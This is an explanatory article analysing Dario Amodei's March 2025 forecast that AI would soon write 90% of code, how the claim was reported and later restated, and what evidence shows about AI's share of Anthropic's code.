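# Dario Amodei's AI coding predictions and his February 2026 defence of them to Dwarkesh Patel

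## What did Amodei predict about AI and code in March 2025?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a cofounder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. He was previously vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

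On 10 March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. People have argued about the statement ever since, and Amodei defended it in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 13 February 2026. Much of the argument is about what he said, which was vaguer and more hedged than most reports of it.

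### Code, pull requests and coding agents

A computer program is a list of instructions written as text in a programming language such as Python. Programmers call this text code and count it in lines. One line might add two numbers or display a message, and a large commercial product has millions of lines. Lines are easy to count but are a poor measure of effort, since a programmer may need a day to find one faulty line and a few minutes to type a hundred routine ones.

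Most professional code is kept in a shared codebase that many people work on at once. To change it, a programmer usually edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those edits to the shared version. *About pull requests*, a guide from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, describes how the edits go through line-by-line review and automated tests before they are merged, which means they become part of the project. Programmers also write a lot of code that is never merged, such as a script to rename some files or a quick experiment that they run once and delete.

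Programmers first used AI as a kind of autocomplete that suggested the next line or block as they typed. Coding agents can work through a whole task. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, in pursuit of a goal. A person describes a task, and the model replies, often with a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests. Software around the model carries out the request, sometimes only after the person approves it, and feeds the result back. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. To add a feature, an agent might search the codebase for the relevant files, edit them until the program runs, and revise them until the tests pass. Robbes and colleagues cite one agent-assisted bug fix that added 75 lines and deleted two, and a new feature from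 another agent that added 380 lines and changed 16 files.

Developers still take part when agents write code. They may supply goals, constraints and feedback, and they inspect and refine the agent's work before it is added to the codebase (*Testing with Coding Agents*, 2026). This makes authorship hard to pin down. If an agent drafts a function and a programmer rewrites a third of it, there is no agreed way to divide the credit. There is also no register of which code came from AI. Agents often sign their contributions, but users can turn the signature off, and Robbes and colleagues note that older autocomplete tools leave no explicit trace.

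Amodei made his prediction exactly two weeks after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison (2025) recorded the release on his software blog on 24 February 2025, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. In its own announcement, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic called the tool a "limited research preview", meaning an early version for outsiders to try. It could read and edit files, write and run tests, and submit code to GitHub. Anthropic said the tool was already indispensable to its own staff and that, in early testing, it had finished in one pass some tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more.

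### An answer about jobs

Amodei was speaking in a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council's president, Michael Froman, asked where he stood between a future in which AI lets everybody do far more than they can now and one in which everybody sits on the sofa collecting a basic income from the state. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two that would depend on policy. He said he had "a fair amount of concern" about jobs, then turned to programming as the field where AI was moving fastest.

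Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" in which AI writes "essentially all of the code". The best source for his wording is the Council's own transcript, published with *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

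Counting from the day Amodei spoke, AI should have been writing 90% of code by some point between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and might have been writing essentially all of it by 10 March 2026, 25 days after Patel published his interview. "And then in twelve months" could also mean twelve months after the 90% mark, which would move the second date to the summer of 2026, but almost nobody has read it that way.

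Amodei committed himself more firmly to the first part of the prediction than to the second. "I think we'll be there" is a forecast. Despite the "I think", it means he expected the thing to happen, and he was wrong if September 2025 passed without it. "We may be in a world" says only that something is possible, so he would not be wrong just because it didn't happen. A critic could still argue that the chance was always negligible and that he should not have raised it, but that is a different and weaker complaint.

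Amodei gave no probability for either part of his prediction. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates one for the first part. If his central guess was the middle of the range, about four and a half months, he was in effect giving roughly a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. That seems a fair interpretation, though the estimate is Redwood's. Elsewhere in the talk, Amodei did give a probability of "70 or 80 percent", but for the much larger claim that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer.

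Amodei's forecast was also part of an argument that most retellings left out. He introduced the forecast with comparative advantage, the economic idea that people can still do useful work alongside someone who is better at nearly everything, by concentrating on what they are relatively best at. Using programming as his example, he said that even with AI writing the code, the programmer would have to specify what the software must do, under what conditions, and what the overall application is. The programmer would also make the main design decision, fit the new code to code that others had written, and use common sense to judge whether a design was secure. As long as people still had to do these tasks, he thought, AI would make them more productive.

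He did not expect that to last. "Eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", he said, until AI could do everything that humans can, in programming and in every other industry. He gave no date for this in his answer. His larger claim from earlier in the talk suggests 2027 to 2029, two to four years from March 2025, since software engineering is done on a computer. The three dates in his full position therefore differ greatly in firmness, and only the nearest was a plain forecast about code.

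### Whose code?

Amodei never said whether he meant all code, code written by professionals, or code written at Anthropic.

Amodei's wording favours the broad readings. He says "the code" without a qualifier, in reply to a question about employment at large, and goes on to a conclusion about "every industry". A forecast about one company's code would have been an odd answer to Froman. People at the time also took the claim to be general. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, publicly disagreed the next day. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quotes him as expecting "more like 20-30%". He would have had no reason to dispute a forecast about another company's code. Six months later, the technology news site The Information still took the prediction to cover "90% of all code".

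The phrase "what we are finding" supports the narrow reading, because a chief executive's "we" naturally suggests the company, and Anthropic could observe its own engineers, who had Claude Code before anybody else. The narrow reading is also more plausible. According to Fore, Google's chief executive was then putting the AI share of that company's new code at a little over 25%. For the world to go from around that level to 90% by September, most programmers would have had to change how they worked within half a year, using tools that in some cases had only just been released, whereas a single company full of enthusiasts might manage such a change.

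Neither point is strong. "We are finding" can simply mean "we are learning", and a doctor who says "we are finding that patients recover faster at home" is not talking only about their own patients. The phrase may not apply to the forecast at all. In a second transcript, from The Singju Post (2025), a sentence ends at "not far from the world" and the forecast begins a new one with "I think". The Council marks its version as uncorrected, so we can't tell from the punctuation which reading is right. The boldness of the forecast is also poor evidence that Amodei did not mean it, because he told the same audience that he was "saying a bunch of crazy stuff".

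Redwood Research tests the prediction against Anthropic's code, which it calls a charitable choice. It says the claim could also reasonably be read as covering all professional software engineering, and that the prediction then looks substantially worse. This assessment is about right. The professional reading fits the conversation best, because Amodei was talking about programmers and their jobs, which have little to do with students' exercises and weekend projects. The Anthropic reading is useful because it is the easiest test. If the forecast failed at Anthropic, it also failed under the broader readings. Amodei's later restatements were closer to the Anthropic reading, since in them he referred to Anthropic and some of the companies it works with.

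### Which lines?

The other gap is which code to count. "Is writing" refers to new code, not the vast stock already in use. But new code could mean only the lines that people merge into a shared codebase, or every line that anyone or anything produces, including throwaway scripts.

AI's share of code can depend on whether we count only merged code or all code. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, half of them written by AI, and its agents also write 4,000 lines of one-off scripts and test runs that nobody keeps. AI wrote 50% of the merged code, but 90% of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines). These numbers are invented, but agents make disposable code so easy to produce that people ask for much more of it, which raises AI's share of all code even if nothing changes in the product.

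Redwood Research prefers to count merged code because that is what people usually mean when they ask how much code an engineer has written. Merged code has passed some kind of check, and a company can count it from its records. It is also closer to what matters for employment. The argument for a wider count is that Amodei said "writing", not "merging", and that at a research company, a script that runs an important experiment once may be worth more than a page of tidy product code. Redwood partly agrees, and would ideally count certain kinds of useful unmerged code if anyone could measure them. It excludes code that AI systems generate to train other AI systems, which no employee would otherwise have written.

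Merged code is the better default measure here. A listener at the Council would have pictured the software that programmers are paid to build, and a figure that rises whenever somebody runs more scripts is of little use for judging the effect on jobs. But Amodei did not specify a measure in March 2025, so he and his critics could choose different ones afterwards.

### How the hedge disappeared

Within four days, two publications had turned the "may" into a "will". Fore, writing in *Fortune* on 13 March, quoted the hedged sentence correctly, but the caption above the story says Amodei predicted that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year. A day later, Shibu (2025) wrote in *Entrepreneur*, in *I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern*, that AI would write "every line of code within the next year", a few lines above the quotation containing "may". *Business Insider* kept the hedge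 in its opening, which Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprints, writing that AI "could be writing all of the code in our software in a year".

Some outlets also changed the firm part of the prediction. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI will write 90% of code* omits the aside containing "I think" from its quotation, so Amodei appears to say flatly that a world where AI writes 90% of code is "3 to 6 months" away. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) starts its quotation just after "I think". The omission is minor, since he did expect this to happen. A September 2025 article, *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, made a larger error. It moved the vaguest part of the prediction, that AI would write "essentially all" code, from twelve months to three.

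The longest-lasting misreading of the prediction is about layoffs. *Fortune* introduced it as one that "could kill thousands of jobs", and by that September Amodei was complaining that people thought he had been proved wrong because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. He had not predicted this. In March he had said that programmers would become more productive as long as AI could not do the whole job. But listeners had reason to hear a warning about employment, because he had raised the figure while explaining why he worried about jobs, and had said that AI would also take over the work programmers still had.

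## What did he say about the prediction in February 2026, and had his account changed?

In February 2026 Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of code "at least at some places", and that this had never been much of a test. He repeated what he had said in March 2025 about what the figure meant for jobs. But he had narrowed his account of whose code he meant, from "the code" in general to the code of Anthropic and an unspecified group of its customers.

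The full transcript is in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel asked what had changed most in the three years since they last recorded. In his first answer, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, plus or minus a year or two, then added, "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code." He was comparing 2026 with 2023, not conceding anything about his March 2025 prediction. He went on to say that models were starting to do PhD-level and professional work and, in code, were going beyond that. It seems he had not foreseen in 2023 that programming would run so far ahead of other fields. By March 2025 he already knew this and said so to the Council on Foreign Relations.

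### "By what metric?"

Patel asked why Amodei thought that a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for AI that outperforms human experts across the board, might be one year away rather than ten. Patel did not ask about the prediction. Amodei said he was most confident about tasks whose results can be verified. Coding is the standard example, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. He expected AI to do coding end to end within one or two years.

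Patel doubted that verifiable tasks make up the whole job. He said that Amodei was himself a software engineer "in some sense", and that part of that work was writing long memos about his grand vision. Amodei replied that such memos are the company's job, not the engineer's. He granted that engineers do write design documents, then said, "We're already almost there for software engineering."

"By what metric?" Patel asked. He wanted to know how much more productive programmers had become, and he thought the number of lines AI writes was a poor measure because of compilers. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. Early programmers wrote those instructions by hand, and compilers now produce nearly all of them. If we counted only the lines that the machine executes, automation would have passed 90% decades ago, yet programmers still have plenty to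 do. The comparison isn't perfect, since a compiler translates decisions that somebody has already made, while a coding agent makes many of the small ones itself. But it was enough for Patel's point that a tool can write almost every line without making programmers unnecessary.

"I actually agree with you on this", Amodei said. He gave no productivity figure at that point, though later in the interview he put the speedup from coding models at 15–20%. Instead, he himself brought up his predictions about code, which he said people had "repeatedly misunderstood". He said he had forecast "eight or nine months ago" that AI would write 90% of "the lines of code" within three to six months. "That happened, at least at some places", he said, naming Anthropic and "many people downstream using our models". But he called this "a very weak criterion". He said people had taken him to mean that the world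 would no longer need 90% of its software engineers, a claim he called "worlds apart" from his own.

This differs from the original in small ways. In March 2025 Amodei said "the code", and in February 2026 he said "the lines of code". That is a natural reading of the original, and probably how most of his audience understood it, but lines are also the unit that makes the forecast look least ambitious. He still did not say whether he meant merged code or everything AI produces. He also dropped the "I think", which made the forecast sound firmer than it had in March 2025.

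Amodei's verdict is looser than his forecast. "That happened" has no date, while the forecast had a deadline of 10 September 2025. If AI first wrote 90% of Anthropic's code in January 2026, "that happened" would be true, but the forecast would still have failed. "Many people" is also easy to satisfy. If a million developers used Claude and one in fifty let it write 90% of their code, those 20,000 people would count as many, but we would still know almost nothing about how much of the million developers' code AI was writing.

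### Five steps from lines of code to jobs

Amodei then laid out what he called a spectrum, to show how far the 90% figure was from mass unemployment among programmers. It has five steps:

1. AI writes 90% of the code. Amodei said this had already happened in some places.
2. AI writes 100% of the code. He called the difference from 90% "a big difference in productivity", but did not say whether anybody had got there.
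3. AI does 90% of end-to-end software engineering tasks, including compiling, setting up clusters and environments, testing features and writing memos. He did not say that anybody had reached this either.
4. AI does 100% of today's software engineering tasks. He spoke of this as something still to come.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%. This was a forecast, "which I think will happen", with no date.

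Amodei presented only the 90%-of-code step as already reached. The fourth step, "100% of today's SWE tasks are done by the models" (SWE is short for software engineering), was still to come, though quoted alone it can look like a claim about February 2026. He had used the present tense for every step up to that point, and his next words, "Even when that happens", only make sense if it had not happened yet. He said that engineers would then still have jobs, because they would find "new higher-level things" to do, such as managing.

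He was vaguer about how close the later steps were. He said "we're already almost there" just before listing the steps, and "we're proceeding through them super fast" afterwards. He forecast end-to-end coding in one or two years, which suggests the third or fourth step would come between early 2027 and early 2028, though he did not connect the forecast to the steps himself.

The number 90 appears three times in the list, for lines of code, tasks and jobs, which probably explains some of the confusion he complained about. The first four steps are about how much of the work AI does, while the last, demand for engineers, depends on how much software people want once it becomes cheaper to make. If they want ten times as much, AI could do nine tenths of the work on each program without putting anyone out of a job. Amodei said he had described this kind of spectrum before, using farming, in his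 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Later in the interview he mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that helps explain why the steps are so far apart. Under this law, the work left for the person limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does a fraction *p* of the job instantly and a person does the rest at the usual pace, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is ten times as fast with 90% of the work automated, and a hundred times as fast with 99%.

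*p* is a share of working time, not of lines of code. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the other 70% on design, reviews and meetings. AI starts writing 90% of the lines, but the 10% left to the engineer are the hardest and used to take half of the coding time. AI then saves 15% of the week, and the engineer works about 1.18 times as fast. If AI writes the hard lines as well, it saves the full 30%, and the engineer works about 1.43 times as fast. These numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, AI could write every line of code and the gain would still be far less than tenfold.

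Going from 90% to 100% of code makes a big difference, as Amodei says it does, only if the leftover lines take up most of the effort or if finishing them means that nobody has to stay close to the code any more. If the last tenth of the lines were no harder than the rest, the engineer in the example would only go from 1.37 to 1.43 times as fast. People at Anthropic do seem to think that the leftover lines are the hard ones. A commenter on Redwood Research's analysis of the prediction recalled an Anthropic employee saying something like "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%".

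### The wrong date and the missing half

Amodei made the prediction eleven months before Patel published the interview, not eight or nine. They can't have recorded the interview long before Patel published it, because Amodei talked about how much revenue Anthropic had added in January.

The slip is in his favour. If he had made the prediction eight or nine months before the interview came out, between mid-May and mid-June 2025, the six months would have ended between mid-November and mid-December. They actually ended on 10 September. Coding agents were improving quickly that year, so two or three extra months could affect whether the forecast came true, and anyone who relies on the dates in the interview will judge it too generously. There is no reason to think he did it on purpose. People often misdate their own remarks, and he was speaking without notes about something he had said at a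 public event almost a year before.

He also didn't mention the twelve-month part of the prediction, that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" by March 2026, then less than a month away. He gave "100% of code is written by the model" as the second step of his spectrum, but didn't say that he had once suggested a date for it. The closest he came was saying some minutes later that Anthropic has engineers "who don't write any code", which describes only some people at one company.

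Amodei's silence doesn't show much. Patel didn't ask, and Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, so he had no failed forecast to admit. Still, someone who knew the prediction only from this interview would think it had just one part, which had come true.

### What he had said the previous autumn

Before telling Patel that the prediction had come true, Amodei had said so at least twice in the autumn of 2025. Those earlier statements differed slightly from each other and from what he said in the interview.

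Redwood Research quotes him as saying in September that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that he had said something like this "3 or 6 months ago", and that people thought it had proved false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. Only the top of that range matches the prediction. At 70%, people still write 30% of the code, three times as much as at 90%. Redwood guesses that Amodei had a vague sense of the share and expressed it in a somewhat misleading way. That seems likely, since a person with a measured figure would normally just give it. The September remark is the only one of his restatements to include a figure below 90%.

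Amodei next discussed the prediction on 15 October 2025, on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference. He recalled predicting that in six months AI models would write 90% of code. Some people thought the prediction was wrong, he said, "but within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with", it was "absolutely true". Benioff asked whether this meant AI was then writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams", Amodei answered, "not uniformly".

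That answer retracts much of his earlier claim. If ten teams each produce the same amount of code, and AI writes 90% of it on four teams and 25% on the other six, you could fairly say that AI writes 90% of the code on many teams, but it writes 51% across the company. Redwood believed at the time that the actual situation was similar, with AI writing around 90% of the code on a minority of teams and closer to 50% across the company.

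Redwood complains that Amodei retracted "absolutely true" without clearly correcting the record, so reporters quite reasonably went with the first version. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* has no qualification in its headline, and its opening sentence puts the figure at about 90% for "most teams", which is more than "many". The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code* reports around 90% of the firm's code. Redwood allows that anyone who followed the whole exchange could come away with a nearly correct picture. That is fair to Amodei, who qualified the claim as soon as Benioff asked. When he first volunteered it, though, he applied it to Anthropic as a whole and called it "absolutely true".

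He was already saying at Dreamforce 2025 that writing 90% of the code is not the same as doing 90% of the job. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes him as saying that a company whose AI writes 90% of the code needs "just as many software engineers", and according to CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025* he said they can concentrate on "the 10% that's the hardest". He made the same argument to Patel four months later, adding the phrase "very weak criterion".

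His account of the benefits may have changed more than his account of the share of code written by AI. According to the summary above the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, he told Benioff in October 2025 that Claude was increasing team productivity roughly tenfold. In February he put the speedup at 15–20%, and said it had been "maybe 5%" six months earlier, in about August 2025. The tenfold figure is the magazine's paraphrase, and a team's coding speed is not the same as a whole company's speed. Even so, someone who heard "tenfold" in October would probably not have guessed that he would later put that summer's speedup at about 5%.

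### The four versions side by side

| When he spoke | Whose code | What he counted | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | Not stated | 90% of "the code" | Three to six months ahead, so by 10 September 2025 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's | "70, 80, 90%" of code written there | True at the time of speaking; he placed the prediction "3 or 6 months" back, when it was about six |
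| 15 October 2025, to Benioff | Anthropic's and "a number of companies", then "many teams" | 90% of code | True at the time of speaking; he placed the prediction six months back, when it was seven |
| 13 February 2026 (publication), to Patel | Anthropic's and that of "many people downstream" | 90% of "the lines of code" | Already happened, no date given; he placed the prediction "eight or nine months" back, when it was eleven |

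He did not separate merged code from code that people run once and throw away in any of the four remarks, though that distinction could matter most to the number. He also never said that AI had reached 90% by the deadline. His September remark was the closest to the deadline, and in it he gave a range that starts at 70%. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes him as saying "absolutely true now" in October, five weeks after the deadline.

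Amodei's claim became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. "At least at some places" is softer than "absolutely true". But in October he ended up claiming 90% only for many teams at Anthropic, and in February he said without qualification that "it happened at Anthropic". AI's share of the company's code may well have risen in those four months, which could explain the stronger claim. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later put the share at "more than 80%" in May 2026, an odd figure to give if it had passed 90% some months before.

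### Did he clarify the prediction or narrow it?

Amodei may have always meant something modest and kept having to explain it, or he may have made a sweeping forecast, seen it fail, and narrowed it to the part he could defend.

The record supports his account of what he had said about jobs. In his original answer, he said that "human productivity will actually be enhanced" as long as programmers still had work that AI could not do. He repeated the point in September, October and February, and again in June 2026. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes him that month as saying that when AI automates 90% of a job, people become ten times more productive in the other 10%, until "eventually it gets close to 100%".

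Even the five steps have a rough precedent in that answer, which went from AI writing 90% of code to essentially all of it, and then to AI that can do everything people can. In February he divided the middle of that progression into steps and added percentages. This looks more like clarification than an excuse invented later, because so much of it was already in the transcript.

Amodei did not say in March 2025 that 90% of code was a weak criterion. He presented it as news, in support of a worry about employment, to an audience he expected to find his views crazy. We should be a little suspicious when a forecaster calls something remarkable before the deadline and trivial after it, even when both descriptions can be defended.

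Amodei's wording counts against the reading that he meant only Anthropic's code. In March 2025 he put no limit on "the code". He added limits later, and his phrasing suggests he knew they were limits. "Some people think that prediction is wrong, but within Anthropic" is how someone defends a claim that was supposed to apply beyond Anthropic, and "at least at some places" is how someone reports that a prediction has partly come true. If he had only ever meant his own company, he could have said so, and the whole dispute would have been about one number. He has had several chances to say it and did not do so in any of these statements. The best evidence for the narrower reading is still the phrase "what we are finding" from the original prediction, which he has not cited.

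The interview contains a better defence of the narrow version, though Amodei didn't present it as one. Much of the conversation after the passage on the prediction is about diffusion, the time companies take to adopt a technology once it exists. Amodei said that individual developers and start-ups take up a tool like Claude Code many months before a large enterprise that sells food, because the enterprise has to get it past its lawyers and security staff and then roll it out to thousands of developers. On this view, AI was able to write 90% of the code more or less on time, but most of the world had not yet adopted it. That may be a fair account of what happened, but it doesn't make the forecast correct, because "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" describes what people are using AI for, not what it could do. He therefore had to allow for slow adoption, which he did not mention in that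 answer in March 2025.

In September and again in February, Amodei corrected the belief that he had forecast mass layoffs. Some people did believe that, and he was right to correct them. But in October Redwood Research had published a different objection, that AI was not writing 90% of the code even at Anthropic, which his correction about layoffs does not address. In February he answered that objection only with the words "happened at Anthropic", and gave no figure or definition of what he was counting.

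Amodei clarified what the prediction meant for jobs and narrowed whose code it covered. The narrowing matters more for judging the forecast, because the forecast was about code. It was not necessarily dishonest. The most likely explanation may be that he was answering a question about employment, used an example from the field he knew best, and had no particular body of code in mind. When people later asked whether he had been right, he would then have looked at the code he could see, which was Anthropic's.

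## Was AI writing 90% of the code at Anthropic?

AI was almost certainly not writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code by September 2025, the forecast's deadline. Its share was probably between half and three quarters. By February 2026, when Amodei told Patel that it had happened, the share was close to 90% and may have passed it. His case is stronger if we also count unmerged scripts and experiments.

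Nobody outside Anthropic can count its code. We have an outsider's estimate from October 2025, remarks by staff in early 2026, and figures Anthropic published in June 2026, along with a chart of how much code its engineers were merging. The chart is the most useful because we can use it to calculate a minimum for AI's share without knowing whether a person or AI wrote each line.

### An outsider's estimate

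In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic and around 90% on a minority of teams. He also made a rough estimate for all code that was at all useful, including scripts that people run once, and thought AI's share was "probably closer to 90% than 50%", which means above 70%.

His standard for merged code was fairly generous to Amodei. He counted anything merged into a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy, including work people would never have bothered with before AI, such as web pages for browsing the results of an experiment. If engineers had written as much code as ever and Claude had added nine times as much, the forecast would have passed his test.

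The evidence behind Greenblatt's 50% estimate is weak. He lists Amodei's public remarks, a claim by an Anthropic employee at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, and private discussions with other employees. He came to think the conference claim was "straightforwardly false". Since the public remarks all suggested a figure well above 50%, the private discussions must have lowered his estimate, but he doesn't say how many there were or what those people could see. An engineer on the Claude Code team would have given him a very different answer from one on a team that barely used it. His 50% is an informed guess that could easily be 15 points off, but it would have to be 40 points too low for the forecast to be right.

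His figure for all useful code is even less certain, as he admits, because it depends on what we include. With AI writing half of the merged lines and all of the scripts, Anthropic would have needed four lines of scripts for each merged line to reach 90% overall, or eight if people still wrote 5% of the script lines. Neither ratio is absurd at a company that runs many experiments, but Anthropic has never published its actual ratio.

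### "Pretty much 100%"

Three months later, some of Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude had been writing 100% of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Nolan (2026) reported his posts on 29 January in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Mike Krieger, who had led Anthropic's product work, put the share at "effectively 100%" around the same time.

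Cherny was in a good position to know how much of his own code Claude wrote. He said that he didn't make even small edits by hand, and that he had shipped 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. So for himself he was counting finished changes to the product, not throwaway scripts. He gave no count for the rest of the company, and a spokesperson contradicted him, telling Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. The spokesperson added that Claude Code, the product Cherny ran, wrote about 90% of its own code.

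Krieger's remark has the same problem. A product executive would mostly see the product teams, and much of Anthropic's code belongs to researchers and the people who run its computing clusters. "Effectively" and "pretty much" are also what people say when they haven't looked up the number. Both men had a commercial reason to round up, since Anthropic sells the tool they were praising.

The spokesperson's range is more believable because it is less flattering, though we don't know whether it covers only merged code or all code. It also nearly matches the range Amodei gave in September 2025, "70, 80, 90%". The two ranges can't both be good descriptions, because the amount of code each engineer merged roughly tripled between the two statements.

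Cherny's post is more useful for dating the change. If Claude had been writing all of his code for a little over two months, he stopped typing code in about November 2025. An anonymous employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months by May 2026, so that person stopped in about December. If Cherny, who heads Claude Code, was still typing some of his code in September, it is hard to believe that the average Anthropic engineer had nearly given it up by then.

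### What Anthropic measured

Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish its figure somewhere more official than a stage interview and to explain its method of measurement. Eight months later the company largely did so, in a report by the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group that studies AI's wider effects. According to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was "in the low single digits".

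That starting figure makes the March 2025 prediction look bolder. If Amodei had Anthropic's merged code in mind, he was forecasting a rise from perhaps 3% to 90% in half a year. The share took about fifteen months to get above 80%. The starting figure may be a little low, because engineers at the time pasted snippets from a chatbot into their editors, which makes the code's origin hard to trace. But even if the true figure was 10%, the company's merged code that March was nowhere near 90% AI-written, so Amodei must have based "not far" on how fast the tools were improving, or on what a few early users were doing with them.

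Anthropic says in a footnote that its figure is the share of lines merged to production (the software it runs) that it can attribute to Claude. It calls this conservative because the system that traces authorship has gaps, so some of Claude's lines are counted as somebody else's. The lines not credited to Claude also include auto-generated code, which ordinary software tools, not people, produce from a template or specification.

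Untraced Claude code and tool-generated lines could change the figure a lot. In an invented example, a team at Anthropic merges 1,000 lines. The company traces 820 of them to Claude and misses another 40 that Claude also wrote. Software tools generated 60 lines, and people typed the remaining 80. Anthropic would report 82%, but Claude wrote 860 of the 940 lines written by either Claude or a person, which is 91%. Anthropic has not published the real size of either gap. It also doesn't say how it credits a line that Claude drafted and an engineer rewrote, and counting such lines as Claude's could overstate its share.

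In the same footnote, Anthropic says that its leaders' higher public estimate of "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code. Amodei had not said so in any of his own remarks on the prediction. The explanation fits Greenblatt's view that the share was higher for all useful code than for merged code, but the figure is still an estimate, and the explanation came after more than half a year of argument about the number.

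By May 2026 the leaders' estimate was easy to believe. AI was writing 80% of merged lines, so one line of AI-written script for each merged line, instead of four, was enough to bring the overall share to 90%.

A high AI share of the code at Anthropic doesn't mean that AI had removed the need for people to write that much code. Greenblatt points out that the company's staff may use AI as much as they can in order to learn how to use it well and to test their own product. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, but staff could prefer the company's own tool without such a reward. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done, and that code counts towards its share. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Counting these fixes is fair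 under the wording of the forecast, which was about who was writing the code, whether or not a person would otherwise have written it.

### A minimum from the lines each engineer merged

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says the amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of just suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

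This gives a minimum for AI's share. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, but still types no more than 100. Claude is the only plausible source for nearly all of the other 700 or more, so AI's share is at least 700/800, or 87.5%. In general, if engineers merge *x* times as much as they did in 2024 and type no more than they did then, AI's share is at least 1 − 1/*x*.

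| Quarter | Merged lines per engineer (2024 = 1) | Minimum AI share | Typing that would put AI at 90%, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about 1.9 | 47% | 19% |
| Q4 2025 | about 2.5 | 60% | 25% |
| Q1 2026 | about 5.8 | 83% | 58% |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 88% | 80% |

Anthropic states the figure of 8 in its text. The other three are approximate readings of the bars in its chart, so the minimums for those quarters are approximate too. For the third quarter of 2025, for example, a bar at 1.7 would give a minimum of 41%, and a bar at 2.1 would give 52%.

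The calculation assumes that engineers typed no more merged code than they did in 2024. That seems safe, since Anthropic describes them as directing and reviewing Claude's work "rather than typing it themselves". They probably typed much less, so the calculated shares are minimums. If they typed half as much as in 2024, AI's share was 74% in the third quarter of 2025, 80% in the fourth, 91% in the first quarter of 2026 and 94% in the second.

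The minimums could be too high. Auto-generated code may also have grown, in which case some of the extra lines came from neither Claude nor a person. Anthropic may also have hired engineers who type more code than their predecessors did. Its comparisons are slightly inconsistent too. In the body of the report, it compares the "typical" engineer with 2024, but in the introduction it says that engineers "on average" ship eight times as much as in 2021–2025. These can't both be exact, because output was already climbing in 2025. The comparison with 2024 makes more sense, since that was the last year before output began to climb. But AI's share of the company's code depends on the total output of all engineers, not on the typical engineer's output. If a few heavy users of Claude merge far more than their colleagues, the total has grown by more than the typical engineer's output has, and the minimum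 is too low.

We can also use the chart to check the other figures. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of merged lines when output was eight times the 2024 level, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review are not typing 60% more than they used to. The 20% much more likely includes auto-generated code and lines by Claude that the company failed to trace, so Anthropic seems to be right that its figure is conservative.

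Greenblatt's 50% seems possible but low. If output was 1.9 times the 2024 level, his figure would mean that engineers were typing 95% as much merged code as in 2024. If output was 2.5 times that level, the average for the quarter in which he was writing, they would have been typing 25% more. He was writing early in that quarter, so the lower multiple may be more accurate, but even then his figure would mean that engineers had barely cut back on typing. The share that autumn was probably above 50%. For it to have been 90% before October, engineers would have had to cut their typing by about four fifths, when Cherny himself had not yet stopped typing code.

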